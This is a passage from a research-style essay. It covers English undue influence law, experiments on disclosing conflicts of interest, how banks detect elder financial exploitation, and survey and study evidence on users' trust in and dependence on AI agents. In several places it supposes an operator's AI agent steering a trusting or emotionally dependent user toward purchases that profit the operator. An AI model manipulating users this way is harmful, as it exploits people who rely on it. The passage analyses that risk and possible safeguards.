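*Tempering the Wind to the Shorn Lamb* describes *Paull v Paull* (2018), in which a solicitor's advice failed this test. A father had transferred his property to his son. His solicitor read him a note on the legal effect of the transfer, but the judge found it "not an easy read" and thought it failed to make clear the main point, that the father could not get the property back. The son left the room during the advice, but this made little difference because the father knew that his son expected them to finish the transfer at the end of the meeting.

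Independent advice comes from someone with no stake in the transaction, who need not be a lawyer. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls adopted a 1911 judgment's statement that the adviser must be free from any taint of the relationship or of self-interest, and must clearly explain the transaction and its consequences. The adviser doesn't have to approve of the transaction. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that a wife was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if they could not. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because many wives would resent the questions, solicitors are badly placed to find out the truth, and a competent adult may make an unwise decision. A solicitor should refuse to go on only in an exceptional case, where someone is obviously doing the client a grievous wrong.

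A person may also need to know certain facts about whoever is influencing them. In *Hewett v First Plus* (2010), a husband persuaded his wife to remortgage their home to pay off his credit cards while he was hiding an affair. The Court of Appeal set the mortgage aside. The wife did not have to prove that she would have refused if she had known. The court asked whether a solicitor advising her would have thought the affair relevant, and had no doubt that one would. On this reasoning, a commission that an operator hides from a user who trusts its AI agent would probably matter too. For example, any solicitor advising on an insurance policy would want to know that the company recommending it earns money from the sale.

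### What a lender has to do

A bank that takes a wife's guarantee usually knows nothing about how her husband got her to agree. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), the House of Lords held that the bank could lose its security anyway, and expected it to warn the wife at a private meeting. Banks sent wives to solicitors instead of holding these meetings, partly because customers might later claim that a manager had made promises during them. In *Judgment*, an alternative feminist opinion in *Etridge*, Auchmuty (2010) argues that lenders had by then shifted the whole burden onto solicitors and that the courts had tolerated it.

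The real *Etridge* decision accepted the use of solicitors but set out what they and the banks must do. If a wife offers to act as surety for what her husband owes, promising to pay if he does not, that alone puts the bank on inquiry. The same goes for husbands, unmarried couples and some other relationships of trust, if the bank knows about the relationship. (Lord Nicholls admitted that "put on inquiry" is a misnomer, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything.) It can then protect itself by following these steps, which lawyers call the *Etridge* protocol:

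1. The bank contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her.
2. It asks her to choose the solicitor. She may use her husband's, but the bank must ask whether she would prefer someone else, and it must wait for her own reply.
3. It sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the purpose of the loan, the husband's existing debts, and the amount and terms of the new borrowing. If the husband will not let the bank share these, the loan cannot go ahead.
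4. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled his wife or that she is not acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.
5. The solicitor meets her face to face without her husband. The solicitor explains in plain language how much she could owe and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, tells her that the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to proceed or would rather negotiate.
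6. With her permission, the solicitor confirms to the bank in writing that this has happened.

The wife's solicitor may also act for her husband. Lord Nicholls saw the danger in this, but thought that a separate solicitor would often add significantly to the cost and that some wives would prefer someone they knew. He reasoned that a solicitor advising the wife owes professional duties to her alone, and must stop if other interests interfere with that advice.

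The bank can normally rely on the confirmation even if the advice was poor, and the wife then has to sue the solicitor. But the confirmation does not protect the husband, who may still be unable to rebut the presumption if the advice did not free her from his influence. An operator that sells its own products through its AI agent is closer to the husband than to the bank, so following a procedure would not be enough. The operator would need evidence that the user had decided independently.

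### Waller-Edwards and the bright line

When Catherine Waller-Edwards began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a property developer, in 2011, she was emotionally vulnerable. She owned a home without a mortgage and had savings of £150,000. He persuaded her to exchange the home, worth about £600,000, and the savings for a house that he was still building and that already had a debt secured on it. A declaration of trust gave her 99% of the new house, but she earned only about £7,000 a year.

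In 2013 Bishop and Waller-Edwards remortgaged the house with One Savings Bank for £384,000. Madge-Wyld and Allan (2025), in *Banks Beware! Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc [2025] UKSC 22*, report that the bank was told £233,000 would pay off the existing mortgages, £100,000 would help buy the couple another home, and £39,500 would clear Bishop's own debts, a car loan and a credit card, which the bank had insisted he pay off. But Bishop used £142,000 of the loan for a divorce payment to his former wife. The same solicitor acted for Bishop, Waller-Edwards and the bank. He knew about the divorce payment, but the law did not treat the bank as knowing what he had learned while acting for the couple. Nobody gave Waller-Edwards independent advice. The relationship ended, the loan fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank sued for possession of the house.

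The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, but she lost at trial and in two appeals. Under *Etridge*, a bank is put on inquiry when someone stands surety for another person's debts, but normally not when a couple borrow for their joint purposes. This loan combined the two. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should look at such a loan as a whole and decide "as a matter of fact and degree" whose purposes it served. Since only about a tenth of the money was going to Bishop's debts, the court treated the loan as joint borrowing. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who gave the judgment, asked how the bank was to know which of them had benefited from the car or the credit card. Rowan (2025) answered in *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail* that the bank could have asked her.

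In June 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Lady Simler held that a lender is put on inquiry if, on the face of a non-commercial loan, more than a trivial part of the money will pay off one borrower's debts. The £39,500 was not trivial, and the bank had not followed the protocol.

She reasoned that taking on a partner's debt for nothing carries the same risk of undue influence whether or not the couple also borrow for something else. She also thought that a lender should not have to judge how risky a particular couple's relationship is. It usually cannot tell who will really benefit from the money, but it can see from the proposed transaction whose debts the loan will pay. The protocol is the same in every case, so a graded test would only make it harder to know when to follow it. Following it is also simple and inexpensive. Madge-Wyld and Allan connect this with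 Lord Hobhouse's observation in *Etridge* that a low threshold lets banks use procedures that need no judgement from their officials.

The rule protected Waller-Edwards partly by luck. The largest misuse of the loan was the divorce payment, which Bishop concealed. His much smaller car and credit card debts put the bank on inquiry, and if he had cleared those some other way, she would probably have lost her home. Wicks and Kilcoyne (2026) make a similar point in *Real property, real impact* about an older case in which a husband pressed his wife into a mortgage and the bank believed the money was for a shared second home. The wife lost, but the new rule would have protected her if the loan had also paid off some of his credit cards.

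Wicks and Kilcoyne describe the protection as broad but not necessarily deep, because it covers many couples who need no help and requires only modest steps for those who do. They also report that the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal has since treated the protocol as one way for a lender to meet its duty rather than the only way, though they expect most lenders to follow it.

### Box-ticking

The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* told the House of Lords that the system was a charade because solicitors gave perfunctory advice and everyone, including the banks, knew it. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. According to Auchmuty, the bank had its own solicitors advise Mrs Etridge, and the one who saw her had her sign the document without explaining it, then told the bank he had explained it. She lost in every court that heard the bank's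 final claim. In a later case, *HSBC Bank v Brown* (2015), a solicitor certified a document for a mother who was putting up her farm as security for her son's debts, though he had never met her. That bank lost its protection, but only because it had not followed the protocol and the solicitor was not acting for her.

Lord Nicholls hoped that clearer instructions would improve the advice. Rowan cites research from about 20 years after *Etridge* in which some solicitors still treated giving it as a box-ticking exercise. Rowan doesn't say how many, so this doesn't show that the advice is usually worthless. *Box ticking justice* (2025), an article in a journal for property lawyers, makes the same criticism and suggests building on banks' existing work against financial crime.

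Rowan also objects that the law rewards lenders for not finding out about their customers. In a 2008 case, a mortgage broker met a woman with cerebral palsy whose partner had presented her as his business associate. Because the broker noticed how passive and confused she was, the lender was put on inquiry and lost its security. If the broker had never met her, the lender would have kept its security. If the law made an AI operator responsible only for what it had noticed, the operator would have a similar incentive not to check its logs for signs of dependence.

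### Experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

An easier safeguard is to tell people that their adviser gains from the advice, so that they can discount it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people do not discount it enough, and that disclosure can also make the advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results of two experiments.

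In the first experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Estimators saw jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed their value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the guess was too high. Some estimators with advisers in the second group were told in a notice, in large bold type, how their adviser was paid.

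The first experiment had a weakness: people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them nearer the truth. The second experiment had 261 participants and used the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and the advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The table compares conflicted advisers who disclosed their conflict with those who did not.

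| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Coin jars (average value $18.16)** | | |
| Average advice | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| **Houses (average price about $190,000)** | | |
| Average advice | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average estimate | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.37 | $0.87 |

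Disclosure significantly increased the exaggeration in both experiments. In the house experiment, the estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the increase, and they earned over a third less. The fall in earnings in the coin experiment just missed statistical significance, so it is weak evidence by itself. Cain argues that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that disclosure also made biased advice feel fairer because the estimators had been warned.

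Disclosure's effect on advisers looks better established than its effect on the people they advise. A later direct replication of the house experiment again found that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on how people used the advice. In the combined results of the two experiments, people were still financially worse off with disclosure.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers followed the advice if the adviser hid this interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who knew of the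 conflict trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) report four further experiments on this discomfort, three with imagined medical consultations and one with real money. They argue that turning down an adviser who has just admitted a conflict can feel like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

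Disclosure has had better results in other experiments. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think that their clients come first, but increase it where they think that self-interest is normal. Cain and Banker (2020) argue, however, that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or financial adviser may be biased without intending it, which makes a warning about bias much harder to use.

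### What would count as independent advice about an AI agent?

A commission notice gives the user a relevant fact, and an operator that hid its commission would be in a worse position in court. But the notice comes from the party that earns the commission, so it is not independent advice. It also may not change many decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had AI shopping agents promote a randomly chosen fifth of an e-book catalogue. When the agents tried to persuade people without a notice, 61.2% picked a promoted book. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. These were short conversations about cheap books, so the result is not direct evidence about someone who has confided in an agent for a year. A user who is fond of an AI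 companion might find it even harder to act on the notice, for the reason Sah and colleagues give, but their experiments did not involve AI.

There is better evidence for a cooling-off period. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people were less likely to follow bad advice if they had time before choosing, or could choose away from the adviser. The separation probably matters more than the time. Pritler thought about his gift for nearly a year while he still depended on Osborn, and the court set the gift aside. Miss Allcard's delay counted against her because she had left the sisterhood. A week's wait would therefore prove little if the user talked to the agent every evening and the agent kept mentioning the purchase. For the wait to be good evidence, the agent would have to avoid the subject throughout.

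The closest match to what English courts accept is a human adviser whom the user chooses and the operator does not pay. The adviser would need the facts that a bank must send to a wife's solicitor, such as the total cost, what the user would have left, and what the operator earns. The adviser and the user would have to talk without the agent. *Paull* suggests that closing the app for half an hour is not enough if the user expects to reopen it and report back. The adviser's fee would be a small cost for someone about to give away most of their savings. It would be far too expensive for a £10 subscription, but a payment that small would rarely raise the presumption anyway.

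Relatives can do the same job if they understand the figures and have nothing to gain. Many would gain from stopping the gift, because money that an old man gives to a company will not reach his heirs. A daughter who expects to inherit may give good advice against the gift, but she is not independent in the sense of the 1911 judgment. Her approval would be stronger evidence than her objection, because it would go against her interest.

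A second AI model would be the cheapest adviser. An English court would be taking a new step if it accepted software as the "independent person" of the 1911 judgment, but the reasons behind that description still help to sort good arrangements from bad ones. A model from the same operator should not count if the operator profits from the purchase, even if the model has a different name and manner. Lord Nicholls let a husband's solicitor advise the wife because the solicitor owed her personal duties, had to withdraw if there was a conflict, and could be sued for bad advice. A second model offers none of these assurances by itself. It is also compromised if it relies on the first agent's notes about the user or summary of the deal, because these come from the party under suspicion.

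If the operator earns nothing from the purchase and the second model starts afresh, the objection about self-interest is much weaker. The two models may still make the same mistakes if they had similar training. Using another company's model avoids the first operator's interest, but that company may have its own, for example if it sells a competing product.

Research by Loewenstein and colleagues also gives a reason not to expect too much from a second opinion. People made proper use of one only when they knew that the second adviser was unbiased and that the first had a conflict of interest, the first adviser's advice was clearly biased, and they received both opinions at the same time. An operator could meet most of these conditions by showing the outside opinion beside its agent's recommendation and labelling the interests behind each. It could not ensure that the bias was obvious, and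 an agent that knows its user well may give advice that is only slightly wrong.

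## How do banks spot financial exploitation, and how often are they right?

By the time a court sets a gift aside, the money has usually been gone for a long time. Bank staff see a payment before it leaves, and sometimes see the customer too, but they have to decide quickly and with little information whether someone is exploiting that customer. They look for red flags, which are signs in a customer's behaviour or account that prompt a closer check.

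In the United States, much of the guidance on red flags comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation*, an April 2024 analysis of those reports, defines such exploitation as the illegal or improper use of an older adult's funds, property or assets. The word "improper" could cover undue influence, but the system mostly deals with crime.

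### From the counter to the report

Imagine a widow of 78 who asks a teller to wire $40,000 to a man she met online. She has never sent a large wire before, and she keeps glancing at her phone. In June 2022 FinCEN published an advisory that lists red flags for such cases. Some concern behaviour:

- the customer seems to be taking directions from someone on the phone and will not hang up;
- an online friend or partner has asked the customer to receive money and pass it on;
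- a carer takes an excessive interest in the customer's money, answers for the customer, or will not leave the customer's side;
- the customer seems afraid of a carer, or fears a nursing home if the carer does not get money;
- a new friend or relative suddenly starts to handle the customer's transactions without proper documents.

Others concern the account:

- constant withdrawals begin from a dormant account with a large balance;
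- the customer buys large numbers of gift cards;
- payments carry notes such as "tech support services" or "winnings";
- the customer closes savings accounts without regard to the penalties;
- the customer stops paying for services that they normally pay for.

FinCEN cautions that no single red flag proves exploitation. Several of the flags resemble the facts of undue influence cases. A carer who answers for the customer resembles the controlling influencer in California's statute, and the new friend with the chequebook resembles Roger Jacobs. Software checks transactions that no teller sees by comparing each one with the account's history.

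The teller next asks what the money is for. FinCEN found that scam victims at the counter often looked nervous and struggled to keep to one explanation. If the widow's answer is worrying, the bank may be able to delay the wire, depending on where she lives. The *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation*, which the Federal Reserve issued with other federal agencies and state regulators in December 2024, notes that some state laws permit such holds and that some of them also protect the bank from liability. The practices it recommends are voluntary. The agencies revised the statement in June 2026, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

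The bank may also call a trusted contact, someone the customer has named in advance. This person normally cannot see the account or move money, but may know whether the widow really has a fiancé.

Finally, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to FinCEN that law enforcement agencies can search. Banks generally must report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000. The threshold is $2,000 for money transmitters and similar businesses, and institutions can report smaller transactions voluntarily. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the problem, and it must not tell the widow, or anyone else involved, that it has filed the report.

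Some states also require banks to alert the police or Adult Protective Services, the local agencies that investigate the abuse of vulnerable adults. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects banks and certain employees from liability for disclosing suspected exploitation to the authorities, if the bank has trained its staff to recognise it. This immunity does not cover stopping a payment, so a bank that does so needs another source of legal protection.

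### How long can a firm hold the money?

Brokerage firms have a national rule on holds, set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) explains the current rules and proposes changes.

Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting, has exploited or will try to exploit the customer. The customer must be 65 or older, or an adult who the firm reasonably believes has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. The first hold lasts 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25. If the firm has reported the matter to a state agency or a court, it can add another 30, for a total of 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. A state agency can ask for longer. The rule permits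 holds but does not require them, whereas a lender that ignored the *Etridge* protocol could lose its security.

Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. In a 2024 survey, 42% of investors said they had named one, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who had not, 81% did not recall anyone asking, and 49% were willing to name one.

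In August 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve longer holds. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that the maximum under Rule 2165 would rise from 55 to 145 business days, nearly seven months. Firms had told FINRA that investigators often did not finish, or even reply, within 55 days. A new Rule 2166 would let firms delay a payment by any adult for up to 10 business days if they reasonably suspected fraud, up from the five FINRA had suggested in January.

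According to InvestmentNews' *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud* (2026), the House voted 414–2 in June for a bill that would similarly let mutual funds pause suspicious withdrawals by older and vulnerable investors. The Senate later passed it unanimously.

Britain lets ordinary banks delay suspicious payments, but for a shorter time. A bank must generally complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, regulations have let it wait until the end of the fourth if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else. Banks also have a financial reason to use this power, because since the same month they have had to reimburse most victims of such frauds, up to £85,000.

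Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict a person's transactions if they reasonably believe that the person will otherwise pay a scammer. The Act is meant for people who can't be persuaded to stop, such as victims who kept paying after police officers and relatives had told them that the investment or the lover was fake. Ministers described the orders as a last resort, and a person under one can still apply for money to live on.

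| Measure | Who can act | What they must suspect | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokerage firm | Exploitation of a customer who is 65 or older, or impaired | 55 business days (145 proposed) |
| FINRA Rule 2166 (proposed) | Brokerage firm | Fraud against any adult customer | 10 business days |
| UK regulations of 2024 | Bank or other payment firm | Fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | Fourth business day after the order |
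| Singapore's 2025 Act | Police, through the banks | The person will pay a scammer | 30 days, renewable up to five times |

Most of these measures require deception. FINRA's January draft of Rule 2166 defined fraud as a third party's deceptive scheme that leads to a request "based on false or misleading information". Only Rule 2165 covers more than deception, since its definition of exploitation includes getting control of someone's money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence". An AI agent that sold a bad investment without saying anything false would therefore fall outside the British and Singaporean powers and the proposed Rule 2166. Rule 2165 might cover that agent's customer if they were 70, but not if they were 40 and healthy.

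### Strangers and people the victim trusts

FinCEN divides exploitation into elder scams, committed by strangers, and elder theft, committed by people the victim knows and trusts. Undue influence falls mostly under elder theft, although many cases of it involve no crime.

Between June 2022 and June 2023, FinCEN received 155,415 reports of suspected elder exploitation, covering about $27 billion. That sum probably overstates losses, because it includes attempted payments, duplicates and money counted both coming in and going out. About 80% of the reports concerned scams. The median amount was $33,499 for scams and $23,762 for theft.

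Strangers may be responsible for less than four-fifths of the exploitation. FinCEN suggests that banks may detect theft less often, and that many thefts may be too small to report. Victims who trust the thief often don't notice the theft, or don't want to complain. AARP, the American organisation for older people, estimated in 2023 that people over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to exploitation, most of it to people they know. If this is even roughly right, the bank reports greatly overstate strangers' share.

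The amounts are uncertain too. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), an earlier study by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found average losses of about $50,000 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. FinCEN later found larger amounts for scams. Scams may have grown, but the two agencies also used different measures, so it's unclear which kind of exploitation costs each victim more.

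The flags seem to catch strangers better than trusted people. A wire to an unknown account abroad stands out more than a cheque to a daughter, which looks like an ordinary family payment. Most of the scam reports also mentioned account takeover, in which a criminal gets into the account and makes a payment the customer didn't agree to. A bank can confirm this by asking the customer whether they approved the payment. That question is much less useful in a case of undue influence, because the customer did approve it and will say so.

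In the theft reports that FinCEN's analysts read, adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of cases, followed by professional carers. Neighbours like Susan Osborn appeared in a negligible number of reports. The high share of adult children is a problem for the trusted-contact system, since many customers would name a son or daughter. FINRA lets a firm leave out a contact it suspects, but this only helps if the firm suspects the right person.

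Newer figures are also mainly about scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 201,266 internet crime complaints from people aged 60 and over, with losses of $7.7 billion. According to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026), those losses rose by about 60% in a year. But people complain to the FBI when they realise that someone has cheated them. Dennis Pritler never thought he had been cheated, so he would not have been in such a count.

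Reports by banks have also increased, from about 2,000 a month in 2013 to nearly 7,500 in August 2019 and almost 16,000 in the second half of 2023. Some of this increase must come from better reporting. Two banks filed a third of all the reports in FinCEN's 2022–23 data. They may just be very large, but the total clearly depends heavily on what a few banks do.

### How often are the flags right?

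To judge how well banks detect exploitation, we need to know how much of it they catch and how many of their alerts are false positives. FinCEN's analysis gives neither figure, because it counts suspected cases without tracking which ones turned out to be exploitation.

FinCEN's other statistics show that investigators use the reports. In its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 91% of about 1,400 database users who answered a survey found the information valuable. Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds that year, and the FBI counted 2,795 convictions of people linked to these reports or to other financial filings. But these figures don't show how often the reports are right. A detective who looks up a known suspect can find the database useful even if most of its reports concern innocent people. And a report can be correct without leading to a conviction,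 especially when the thief is the victim's son and the victim will not testify.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks and wants lighter reporting rules, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In a year, they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. These figures cover money laundering and other crimes as well as exploitation, and the police may ignore good reports for lack of time. Even so, the figures suggest that staff dismiss most of what the software flags, and that banks seldom learn whether the remaining suspicions were correct.

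Training seems to help bank staff catch exploitation. Researchers at Virginia Tech ran a six-month trial of BankSafe, an online course that AARP developed for bank and credit union staff. Trained employees reported about four times as many suspected cases as untrained ones and saved 16 times as much of their customers' money. This is good evidence that training makes staff more willing to act, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because an employee who became suspicious of everyone would also report more cases and stop more money. Ruling this out would require checking which of the stopped payments were legitimate.

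Psychologists have tried to measure the customer's vulnerability instead. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues at Wayne State University developed a 17-question scale that asks older people, for example, how often they worry about money decisions and whether they wish they had someone to discuss them with. The scores distinguish people who report past exploitation from those who do not, though far from perfectly. The scale may help a social worker decide whom to visit, but a bank can't use it to determine whether a particular cheque is a gift or a theft, since an anxious, lonely person can still give money freely. Past exploitation could also cause some of the worry that the scale measures, because most people would worry about money after losing it to a relative.

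If a bank trains a detection model on its own past reports, about four-fifths of the examples of exploitation will probably be scams, and the thefts that nobody noticed will be labeled as normal payments. The model could then score very well in testing and still miss most exploitation by trusted people. Exploitation is also rare among payments, so even an accurate model would flag many innocent ones.

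The figures on holds also don't show how often firms were right. In a 2020 FINRA survey, 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. FINRA takes this as a reason to allow longer holds, which is fair if the customer is in danger. But a matter can also stay open because there was nothing to find and nobody at the agency had time to close the file.

### Is a hold paternalistic?

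A hold stops competent adults from using their own money, sometimes for weeks, because an employee is worried about them. FINRA acknowledges that some investors will feel the intrusion on their autonomy outweighs the protection, and that they may miss investments or time-sensitive payments. It says it cannot estimate how large these harms are. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, objected to "months-long freezes" on customers who have done nothing wrong.

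A bank's hold on a payment restricts the giver before anyone has proved exploitation, because of a suspicion the giver may find insulting. Lord Justice Bowen defended the doctrine of undue influence on the ground that it restricts the recipient and not the giver, so his defence does not apply to holds.

The charge of ageism is strongest against Rule 2165, which covers everyone aged 65 or over, regardless of their mental sharpness. The FBI's figures don't show a natural boundary at that age. The average loss per complaint, calculated from them, rises steadily from about $5,000 for people in their twenties to $18,000 in their forties, $30,000 in their fifties and $38,000 from 60 upwards. Much of the rise is probably because older people have more to lose. The Federal Reserve statement also warns banks that their policies must not lead to unlawful age discrimination in lending.

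The main reply is that a delayed payment can usually still be made later, while a completed one often can't be recovered. FinCEN runs a programme that tries to recover money stolen from businesses and individuals through online crime. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen money to it. The programme's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, about a quarter. Older victims also have less time to earn the money back. These are good reasons for a delay of a few days, during which the firm can talk to the customer away from whoever is pressing them. They are much weaker reasons for a seven-month hold, which may itself cause the customer to lose a house purchase or a year's care.

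Some details make holds easier to accept. The customer chooses the trusted contact, and under FINRA's guidance, a firm that restricts a whole account must still allow payments for ordinary bills. Rule 2166 would partly address the complaint about age by covering all adults, though its delay would be much shorter.

Banks can also do serious harm when they suspect too many people. The Federal Reserve statement cites two December 2023 orders against U.S. Bank as examples of regulators taking action over account restrictions. During the pandemic, the bank froze tens of thousands of prepaid card accounts on suspicion of fraud, and many of the people it locked out were waiting for unemployment benefits. The case shows how false positives can harm people who have no other money, although it was not about older customers.

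### What a bank cannot see

A bank sees the amount, date and recipient of a payment. It may also see the customer, and perhaps whoever came along, but not the months of conversation that led to the payment. A judge asking how the person's intention was produced most wants to know about those conversations.

Pritler's gift would have shown several warning signs. A recent friend was handling his money, he sold his investments despite a large tax bill, and nearly everything went to one person. If a bank had held the payment and telephoned him in hospital, he would have said, truthfully, that the gift was his own idea. The bank could have given him the figures he lacked, which would have met one of the Court of Appeal's objections. But a telephone call could not have shown whether he was deciding independently of the woman who brought him his meals.

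Bank tellers see only some of the signs of exploitation, and they are seeing fewer. FinCEN reports that people who exploit older customers increasingly use cash machines, online transfers and payment apps, which keep them away from staff who might notice the exploitation. Honest customers have moved to the same channels for convenience, so using them is hardly suspicious.

An AI agent would set off few of these flags. It does not stand beside the customer at the counter or need a wire to an unknown account overseas. An AI companion's user might be as attached to it as the widow is to her online fiancé, but the payments would go to a well-known company or an app store. If a purchase goes through an app store, the bank may see only the store's name and be unable to tell a present for an AI girlfriend from a crossword game.

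Small payments are also harder to detect. A $20 monthly subscription would take almost 21 years to reach the $5,000 reporting threshold. Someone who spends $400 a month on virtual gifts would reach it in just over a year, but the bank would have to report the charges only if it had reason to connect them and find them suspicious. Monitoring software compares each payment with the customer's history, so regular payments tend to look safer over time. After several months, the $400 is part of that history, and the software may be more likely to react if the payments stop than if they continue.

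But if a user made a large transfer, such as selling their investments to buy into a fund that an agent recommended or giving their savings to a cause its operator supported, the bank or broker would have roughly the same chance of noticing as it had with Pritler. If it noticed, it would ask the user whether anyone had told them to make the payment. A user who thinks of the agent as software, or who believes the idea was their own, would say no.

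## Do users trust and depend on AI agents in the way the law looks for?

AI operators have the conversations that lead to a payment, which banks don't see. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published research on their users' conversations since 2025, so we can now ask, at least roughly, whether people deal with an AI agent as a patient deals with a doctor or as a customer deals with a bank.

Psychologists and pollsters have measured something close to, but not quite the same as, what judges mean by trust and ascendancy in AI users. Their findings are useful, but they can't settle whether a particular user would win in court.

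### Trust with money

Most Americans don't trust AI with their money. In spring 2026, Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones polled 5,075 adults. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's expertise on managing money, and only 3% had a great deal (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). In the same poll, 79% had at least some confidence in human financial advisers and about a quarter had a great deal, according to Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*.

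Even so, 18% of people who had sought financial advice in the past year had asked an AI tool. Fewer people act on what AI tells them. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,000 adults in which 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what AI told them, and 5% had made a specific investment on that basis.

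Some surveys give much higher figures. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports a survey for the bank TD in which 77% of Generation Z and 30% of baby boomers said they used AI to make financial decisions. The difference from Gallup's figures probably has a lot to do with what people count as using AI to make a decision. Gallup's lower figures seem more reliable because Gallup drew its sample from a panel designed to represent the population.

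Survey averages matter less in court, because a court asks how much one claimant trusted one other party. Even three per cent of American adults is several million people. Someone who has little confidence in AI in general may still trust the agent they have talked to every day for a year.

The trust that judges have in mind also differs slightly from confidence in expertise, because it depends on expecting the other person to look after your interests. A wife who leaves the couple's finances to her husband may trust him in this way even if she thinks little of his business sense.

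### Reliance on advice

People can like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some talked it over with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some decided alone. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. This result supports the view that the worry about influence is overblown, but a court would expect little influence from a single chat with a new adviser.

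The best evidence on long-standing users comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. A severe risk of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

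The researchers kept this potential separate from actual harm. They compared it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but may use that position well. English judges similarly distinguish a doctor's influence from its misuse.

Reliance on advice is closest to what the researchers called action distortion potential, in which users hand over decisions that depend on their values. These users asked the AI what they should do, accepted the answer and came back for the next instruction. Personal relationships were the most common subject, but financial matters were also fairly common. The researchers separately rated how much users needed the AI in order to function, and analysed 3,850 conversations that they rated moderate or severe. One summary describes users who asked whether to shower or eat first.

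These figures count conversations, not people, and the models judged each conversation separately. Someone who relied on Claude a little every evening for a year would appear as hundreds of mild cases. A court would be most interested in the combined effect of those conversations, which the study's method could not show.

### Emotional dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT in a controlled trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Their measure of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, covered distress at being separated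 from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After a week the average was 1.45, so most participants hardly depended on it.

The table gives regression coefficients for scores at the end of the trial, adjusted for scores at the start. The two columns use different units, so only the signs can be compared across columns.

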